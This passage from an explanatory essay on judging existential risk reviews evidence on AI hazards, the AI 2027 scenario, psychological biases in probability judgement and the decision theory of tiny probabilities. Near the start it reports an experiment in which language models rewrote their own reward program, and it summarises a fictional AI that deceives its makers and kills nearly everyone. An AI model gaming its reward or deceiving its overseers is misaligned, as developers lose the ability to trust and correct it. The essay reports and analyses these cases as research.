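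"Speculative" is even easier to misunderstand, because people normally use it for a claim with no evidence. Autonomous replication received this grade because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. The grade also doesn't always distinguish a study that observed dangerous behaviour in an artificial setting from one that observed none.

A positive result may still be only weak evidence, as research on reward hacking shows. In one experiment, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that models can learn such behaviour, but not how often they would learn it without this unusual training.

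None of the studies scored "reasonable" on whether its results would hold in the real world. Better experiments could fix part of this, but responsible researchers cannot let a dangerous AI system try to escape to see whether it succeeds, or release a mirror bacterium to see whether it survives. For the worst hazards, a low score may therefore reflect the limits of safe research.

The studies also tested only systems released by mid-2025. Even for those systems, the verdict on situational awareness depended on how strictly the researchers scored the studies, so it is an especially poor guide to the models of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues recommend better tests and continued monitoring, which makes sense when the evidence is weak and the technology is changing quickly. Deciding whether to restrict AI would also require considering how bad the outcome would be and what would be lost through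 the restrictions, which the grades do not include.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario of loss of control is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It is a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he left OpenAI in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

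The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company competing with Chinese and American rivals. OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up AI research, and uses them to build better ones. During 2027, AI advances from fully automating programming to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in every field. Researchers find signs that the latest system is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can understand better, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

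*AI 2027* is unusual because it is deliberately full of predictions that others can check. Shell's planners wrote several futures and did not expect any of them to happen exactly as described. *AI 2027* describes one detailed path with two endings, and has a year in its title. Readers could easily take it as a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, but in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give later dates as their own central estimates. Kokotajlo expected the full automation of programming in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s.

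Many critics thought the story moved too fast. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind it before publication and concluded that AI would take longer to match the best human programmers, because of research bottlenecks, AI companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. In the same month as *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly.

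The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the mathematics behind the dates. One version of the authors' model tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Under this assumption, AI can do tasks of any length within about four years, almost regardless of its starting ability. The early date therefore comes largely from the choice of curve, and a few years of data are not enough to show whether progress will follow that curve or a slower one.

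The predictions for 2025 were fairly accurate. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their descriptions were on schedule, including AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. They estimated that progress on numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they had expected the best AI to score 85% on a programming test by the middle of 2025, but it scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. They had also imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the actual gap was closer to two months or less.

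The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories because seven of their 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. They were grading their own work, though they published their data. The *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent project that gives the evidence for and against each prediction. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its predictions seemed "scarily close" to what had happened.

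Because the scenario included specific dates, not just a vague claim that AI would become powerful "soon", Lifland and Kokotajlo could also use it to revise their expectations. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the rapid advance they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

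Most of the predictions checked so far concern the speed of AI progress and its commercial success, and some were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit, for example, that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it. The story's deadly ending also requires an AI system to develop goals that its makers did not intend, hide them and overpower everyone who tries to stop it. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 is not evidence for or against any of these steps. If AI reaches the abilities in the story several years late, people will have more time to prepare, but the system may be just as dangerous.

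## How does imagining a catastrophe distort judgement of its likelihood?

Someone who has just read a month-by-month account of the end of the world, such as *AI 2027*, has pictured that ending more clearly than any other future. In studies since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome they can picture in detail and underestimate the probability of one that nobody has described to them.

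### Why added detail makes a story more believable

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

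The invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every future that contains both also contains the break. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is outspoken, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students at the University of British Columbia, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman think people answer such questions by judging how well each option fits the person described. Adding feminism makes the option fit Linda better, even though the added detail can only make the option less likely to be true.

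Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked several things the police might find by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the description added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. A disaster scenario contains motives and causes of this kind at every step.

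Expertise in the subject gave little protection. When 103 hospital physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, they put a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone in 91% of direct comparisons. Misreading the question probably doesn't explain this, since 60 of the 62 physicians whom Tversky and Kahneman asked said they had not taken "the patient has symptom B" to mean "the patient has only symptom B".

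Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but they disagree about how often it reflects bad reasoning, because far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman, who held opposing views on this, published joint experiments in 2001 with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter, and still did not fully agree.

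The Istanbul result is open to a different objection. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first group had overlooked. At least one group's average must have been wrong, but the error may have been that 0.14% was too low. (Relations survived 1983, as either figure would lead one to expect.)

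Tversky and Kahneman themselves suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded, and that this much higher probability pulls up their estimate for the two events together. Both explanations may be partly right. In a second pair of questions, the forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36% chance to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The gap was smaller, perhaps because a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices.

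### Picturing the outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but imagining it had no detectable effect on their predictions of the team's win-loss record. Students who also explained how the outcome came about gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

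Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. If that is right, an outcome that is hard to picture should seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by telling students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who tried to imagine having them rated their chance of catching the disease higher when the symptoms were familiar and lower when they were hard to picture.

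The most dangerous existential hazards may not be the easiest to picture. Most people can imagine a city after a nuclear explosion, but an immune system failing to recognise a mirror bacterium is much harder to imagine. Someone who tries to picture this and fails may feel reassured.

The imagining experiments were small, but the availability heuristic has held up in a much larger test. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked people whether certain letters appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most chose the first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, although those letters are more common in third place. The Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment with about 2,900 participants and found the same bias. This is good evidence that ease of recall affects judgements of frequency, but it does not show how much a frightening scenario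 changes anyone's estimate of the likelihood of extinction.

Judgements about real dangers show a similar pattern. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes, at 564 when the true number was about 99, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, at 1,476 when it was about 39,000. Two American newspapers similarly ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues caution that the newspapers may have reflected their readers' concerns as well as shaping them.

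### Dividing an event into parts

A writer can also make an event seem more likely by listing the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. When other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%, though the three categories cover the same deaths.

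The theory is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a description seems more likely when it brings more evidence to mind. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence someone thinks of for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the strength of the evidence for its alternative A, then:

Judged probability of H = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose someone's evidence that a dam will fail has a strength of 1, and their evidence that it will hold has a strength of 4. They judge the chance of failure to be 1/5, or 20%. If an engineer then mentions earthquakes, overflow and poor foundations, the evidence for failure might rise to 2 and the estimate to 2/6, or 33%. If the engineer instead describes the ways the dam could hold, the evidence for holding might rise to 8 and the estimate might fall to 1/9, or 11%, although the dam is the same in all three cases.

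The students might have taken the mention of a cause as a hint that it was common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to take their own digit as a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Unpacking does not always have this effect. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that estimates for the parts sometimes added up to more than the estimate for the whole and sometimes to less. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people judged a category less likely when its description listed untypical examples plus "any other" than when it gave only the category's name. A campaigner who illustrates "human extinction" with its most untypical causes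 could make it seem less likely.

### Dangers missing from the list

The reverse error occurs when people do not notice what is missing from an incomplete list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of the branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, with the estimates required to total 100.

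People who saw a shortened diagram should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table compares the share they should have given this category, judging by the answers of people who saw the full diagram, with the share they gave it.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
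| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average but still missed half of what had been removed from the diagram. The groups were small, but a second study by the same team produced the same result. In that study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. When the researchers split one branch into two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems. Adding detail within the branches had only a small effect, so a longer description does not always raise an estimate.

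*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust would be reasonable in ordinary life, where a mechanic's list usually includes the main faults. It is a poor assumption for a new technology, because the people who draw up the list may not know the main faults.

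Reactor engineers have made this kind of omission. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to be independent, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

Hazards with no precedent are especially easy to overlook. In the early 1960s, the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains prepared for losses no greater than those from the worst flood they had recently experienced. He blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Similarly, sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and fall as memories fade. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so if people rely this much on memory, they will probably pay too little attention to the risk of one between frightening stories.

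### Five steps or ten routes

The two errors are easy to compare with some arithmetic. Suppose a story of catastrophe has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

Now suppose that a different catastrophe could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance. The chance that a given route does not lead to disaster is 98%, so the chance that at least one does is:

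1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

The story is less than twice as likely as the list. Someone who judged each case by its typical number would put the story at about 80% and the list at about 2%, and so would think the story 40 times as likely.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. One bet paid if a single draw from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance. A third required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. Most people chose the less likely bet in each comparison, preferring the 48% bet to the 50% bet and the 50% bet to the 52% bet. They did so because people start from the probability of a single draw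 and adjust it too little, whether down from 90% or up from 10%.

A story can also be more convincing than a list of separate routes to the same outcome, because each step gives a reason to expect the next and the steps form one picture. A reader can judge each of ten routes on a list unlikely without asking how likely it is that none of them will happen. Tversky and Kahneman note that this makes a plan's success seem more likely than its failure, since success is a single sequence of likely steps and failure can come about in many unlikely ways.

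A list of possible failures can also alarm people. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by going through all the improbable ways nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed. The listeners may think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." Hearing the list may raise their estimate of the risk above what it was when they had no routes in mind, but still leave it below the true total.

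The arithmetic also depends on how the events are related. If all ten routes lead to disaster exactly when the same rare condition occurs, their combined chance is only 2%. If a story's later steps almost always follow from the first, the chance of the whole story may be close to 80%. If the five-step story and the ten routes are independent ways of reaching the same catastrophe, the overall chance is 1 − (0.67 × 0.82), or about 45%.

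### Knowing the probability and ignoring it

Even people who know how likely a catastrophe is may hardly use that probability. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. He argued that when a possible harm arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to the chance that it will happen.

Sunstein relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but the median rose by less than half. Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a small risk of cancer. A gruesome description of the disease raised the amount,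 while a tenfold difference in the risk had much less than a tenfold effect.

Emotion may not fully explain why people are insensitive to probability. In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov pointed out that it is easy to multiply $20 by 1%, but not an electric shock. They found a similar insensitivity when the outcome was an ordinary object. They also found that people paid more attention to probabilities when they could compare them side by side, which is encouraging because presenting a comparison is easier than removing a fear.

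Both explanations can apply to existential risks, because the harm is horrifying and has no price. Someone who responds the same way to a 1 in 10 chance of extinction as to a 1 in a billion chance is ignoring a 100-million-fold difference in likelihood. Public debate can make this worse. In the 1970s, leading genetic engineering researchers warned about the hypothetical dangers of newly created organisms and soon regretted it. According to one account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received".

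People may treat a small probability as zero when they have no vivid picture of the outcome. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk of driving were more favourable to seat belts than people who considered the risk of a single trip. At the time, a fatal car accident happened about once in every 3.5 million trips in the United States, so going without a seat belt on any one trip seemed reasonable. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of death was 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33%. An existential risk of 1 in 1,000 per year also sounds small, but it comes to about 9.5% over a century.

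### Which remedies work?

Warning people about the bias is not enough. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants to avoid the biases in their estimates of causes of death, the participants could not. Training helps if the problem is easy to recognise. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the conjunction fallacy when they rated the two statements about Linda directly. But when Tversky and Kahneman hid the same two statements in a list of eight, more than 80% of doctoral students in decision science committed the fallacy.

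Changing the question helped more. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. 65% made the error of giving the second group a higher figure than the first. The error rate fell to 31% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, and to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11%. These large improvements show only that more answers were consistent, and consistent answers can still be far from the truth. The method may also be harder to apply to existential risk, because 100 versions of the next century are harder to picture than 100 men.

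Estimating each step of a scenario separately extends this remedy. It prevents a reader from accepting the whole story at once, but it can also make the scenario seem too unlikely. If ten steps are each 99% likely, the whole scenario is about 90% likely, but a cautious analyst who never goes above 90% for any step will put it at about 35% at most. The same caution makes the total too high when the analyst considers many separate routes to catastrophe. An analyst who gives each of 100 independent routes at least a 1% chance, because anything lower feels overconfident, will put the total chance at 63% or more.

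Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a cruder rule in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Istanbul experiment. He thinks the forecasters should have become wary at the word "and" and cut their estimate by at least a factor of four. That roughly matches the gap between 0.47% and 0.14%, but the estimates for the oil questions differed by less than a factor of two. No fixed penalty can be right for every detail, because some details are nearly certain once the rest of the story happens.

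Another remedy may be to consider a rival scenario, although considering a whole set can make everything seem likely. In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who had explained one outcome became less confident in it after explaining another, provided the alternative was plausible. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked specialists to estimate the chances of various futures for Canada and Japan, then took them through detailed scenarios for each. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many different ideas. Foxes usually predicted better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but they could see something plausible in every scenario, and their accuracy suffered.

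Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert begins with 60%, 30% and 10% for three futures, and scenario exercises push these to 60%, 50% and 40%. Rescaling gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The third future is still rated nearly three times as likely as it was at first, although the expert has heard only a good story about it and no new evidence. Fischhoff's participants also had to make their answers add up to 100, and they still overlooked the missing branches.

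Imagination can sometimes improve a judgement if people combine it with evidence. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 COVID-19 project that paired facts about the risk with an exercise in imagining the consequences. The combination made people's perception of the risk more accurate. The researchers relied on infection data to check the answers.

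A record of actual failures is also the best protection against omissions, because it includes causes that nobody thought to list. When the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved every problem that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues noted that engineers seldom calculated the chance that a new dam would fail, though about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. An engineer with a complete-looking diagram and an estimate of one in a million could have learned from that figure that something was probably missing. No such figure exists for a hazard that has never caused a catastrophe.

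## How much should a small chance of extinction weigh in a decision?

Someone who has a usable estimate of the chance of extinction still has to decide how much to give up to lower it. In terms of expected value, a precaution is worth the amount by which it lowers that chance, multiplied by the value of everything extinction would destroy. People disagree about how large that value is, and about whether multiplying makes sense when the chance is tiny and the loss is enormous.

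### Counting people who do not exist yet

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add 80 million deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also end a history that might have lasted another billion years.

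Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this thought into a calculation. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there is room for 10^16 future lives, or ten quadrillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, in expectation:

1/100,000,000 × 10^16 = 100,000,000 lives

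Counting only people now alive, the same reduction would save 80. The table shows how the gap affects precautions of different sizes.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, people now alive | Expected lives saved, 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
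| 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | 10 |

In the last row, the whole case for acting depends on future generations.

Bostrom also considers a future in which most minds run on computers, with room for at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by 1 in 10^20 would be worth 10^30 lives. Bostrom's paper gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10^20. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader reports being unable to make sense of it. The two totals differ by a factor of ten billion, yet the argument seems about equally strong with either. That is a reason to be wary of such totals, since an error this large would be hard to miss in an ordinary budget.

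The calculation also depends on ethical assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead holds that it matters that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. Changing just one of these assumptions can greatly shrink the total value of the future. If a benefit counts for 1% less with each year of delay, an endless future with a constant population is worth only about 100 times the present year.

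Toby Ord's *The Precipice* also gives great weight to future generations, but adds reasons that do not depend on summing the value of future lives, such as a duty to the past generations whose work we have inherited. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He does not treat it as absolute, because people have other moral aims.

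### What people now alive would pay

A government can justify spending on existential risk by counting only the benefits to people alive today. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. The agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

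Shulman and Thornley considered a set of precautions against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion. They thought it would lower the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For about 330 million Americans, that is 330,000 expected lives:

$400 billion ÷ 330,000 ≈ $1.2 million per life

American agencies commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million, so the programme easily passes the test. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement rather than a measurement, but at $10 million per life the programme would break even with a reduction of only 0.012 points.

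In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compared AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of its people. Many experts consider the danger from AI at least as great. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending around 5% of output annually. Jones also built a model that allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. In most versions, the best level of spending was at least 1% of output, or roughly $300 billion a year, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

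The $100,000 figure is less reliable than it looks. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from much smaller risks, such as the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Those estimates may not scale up to larger risks, because people can't pay more than they have. It is even harder to know how much the spending would lower the risk.

An argument that counts only the living limits how much reducing the risk can be worth. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so lowering the risk by one in a trillion is worth about $3,300 to the whole country. Shulman and Thornley saw this limit as an advantage, because an argument based on the vast future could require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices, which voters in a democracy would not accept.

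### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God probably does not exist. Believing requires only a finite sacrifice, and the reward if God exists is infinite, so any chance above zero is enough to justify trying to believe. The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards honest unbelief. This is an example of Hansson's test of alternative effects.

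Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, raises the same problem without infinite rewards. Kosonen, in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, describes a stranger who asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the chance that this is true is one in a trillion, the expected return is:

10^18 × 1/10^12 = 1,000,000 happy days

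If the victim thinks the stranger is less likely to deliver, the stranger can promise more. The victim can escape by lowering the probability they assign to each promise at least as fast as the promises grow. This is reasonable up to a point, since anyone can name a larger number without having any more power to deliver. But it is hard to explain why the probability should keep falling that fast, however large the promise.

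### The devil's offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that the problem remains even when everyone knows the probabilities, so bad evidence from an obvious fraud like the mugger can't fully explain it. In their example, the devil offers someone with one year to live a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead, and immediate death otherwise. This seems a good trade. The devil then offers ten times as many happy years for another 0.1% cut in the chance of success, and keeps making similar offers.

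After ten trades, the person has a 99% chance of ten billion happy years. After 50,000, they have a chance of 10^50,000 years, but the probability of living to enjoy them is:

0.999^50,000 ≈ 1 in 5,000,000,000,000,000,000,000

Each offer looks better than the last, but accepting them all means almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive.

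A reckless person would give up any certain good, however great, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. This is called fanaticism. The corresponding view about harms matters more for extinction. Someone who holds it would accept a certain disaster to remove a tiny chance of a much worse one.

At some point, a timid person refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of success, however large the prize. They might turn down a 98.9% chance of a trillion happy years to keep a 99% chance of a billion. One way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. But if the limit is very high, a person may still gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and if it is low, they have to accept that saving a trillion people is hardly better than saving a billion.

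Someone with intransitive preferences accepts each trade but would rather have the original year than the final gamble. This fits many people's reactions to the story. But the devil could keep offering them the same trades, charging a small fee each time to return to the original year.

### An argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) accepts the reckless option. He imagines a donor with $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent a death from malaria. Another studies whether positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future, could run the computations of happy minds. Donating to this research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that the research can be the better choice, and that those who deny this have to accept something even stranger.

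One argument uses two principles. The first is stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. The second is that events on a distant planet that nobody here can influence should not affect which option is better here.

The choice is between a safe option that creates one happy life and a gamble with a 19% chance of creating ten and otherwise none. The distant planet has a 19% chance of having no happy lives, in exactly the case where the gamble would pay off. Otherwise it has between one and nine, with a 9% chance of each number. The table gives the chance of each total number of happy lives across both places. It is a small version of an example by Kosonen in *Tiny probabilities of great value*.

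| Total happy lives | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

The gamble moves ten percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so the first principle implies that it is better. The second principle implies that it is also better when we ignore the planet. A 19% chance is not tiny, but the same construction works for any probability if the prize is large enough and the planet has enough possible populations.

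The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has a strong reply, which is that the two principles conflict. In one game, someone flips a dime until it lands heads. The game creates two happy lives if that takes one flip, four if two, eight if three, and so on without limit. A second, worse game always creates one life fewer. Playing the worse game both on Earth and on the distant planet therefore seems worse than playing the better game in both places.

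Russell adds a coin flip to the worse games. If it lands heads, Earth gets one life and the planet gets one life fewer than twice the better game's prize. If it lands tails, they swap prizes. Each place then has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on, as in the worse game. But the two places together always get twice the better game's prize, so two worse games are as good as two better ones.

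Defenders of fanaticism can limit the principle about distant planets to cases where the chances in the two places are independent. That removes the contradiction, and fanaticism still follows. The contradiction also depends on unlimited prizes, so it may have little bearing on ordinary choices. Russell gives anyone who finds fanaticism absurd a reason to suspect the second principle, but he has not refuted fanaticism.

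### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019) defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always follow expected value may needlessly face a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. He calls it "Nicolausian discounting" after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

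The proposed thresholds for ignoring a small probability differ enormously. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable men ignored that chance. The Marquis de Condorcet used similar reasoning to reach 1 in 144,768. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for individual decisions, and far smaller figures for events on the scale of the Earth or the universe. Monton's figure is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he allows people to choose different ones within reason. A 1% chance of extinction is too high to ignore under any of these thresholds.

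A more basic difficulty is deciding which probability to compare with the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 5 million per hour, which is below the thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and Borel. The chance per microsecond is below Monton's too. As Kosonen says, it would be mad to ignore a large risk for this reason, but the simplest version of the rule does not prevent this.

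Pooling a risk over a longer period has the opposite effect and can make it too large to ignore. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on natural extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 per year, which Buffon could ignore, but 1 in 8,700 per century, which he could not. The same problem arises with seat belts, since the risk can be counted per trip or per lifetime.

One repair is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore a very thin slice of probability at each end. Splitting an outcome into smaller pieces no longer matters, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking. Kosonen thinks extinction would usually still count, since the outcomes worse than it and the outcomes better than it are each likely enough to fill the ignored slices. But people who follow this rule sometimes pay to keep things they could have kept for free.

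Rounding down also causes problems for choices below the threshold. A free ticket with a minuscule chance of saving a city is clearly better than no ticket, but someone who rounds the chance to zero has to call them equal. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists this among the main objections. A rule that uses tiny probabilities only to break ties would handle the ticket, but it fails in more complicated cases.

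The objection with the most practical importance concerns people who act together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid on its way to Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

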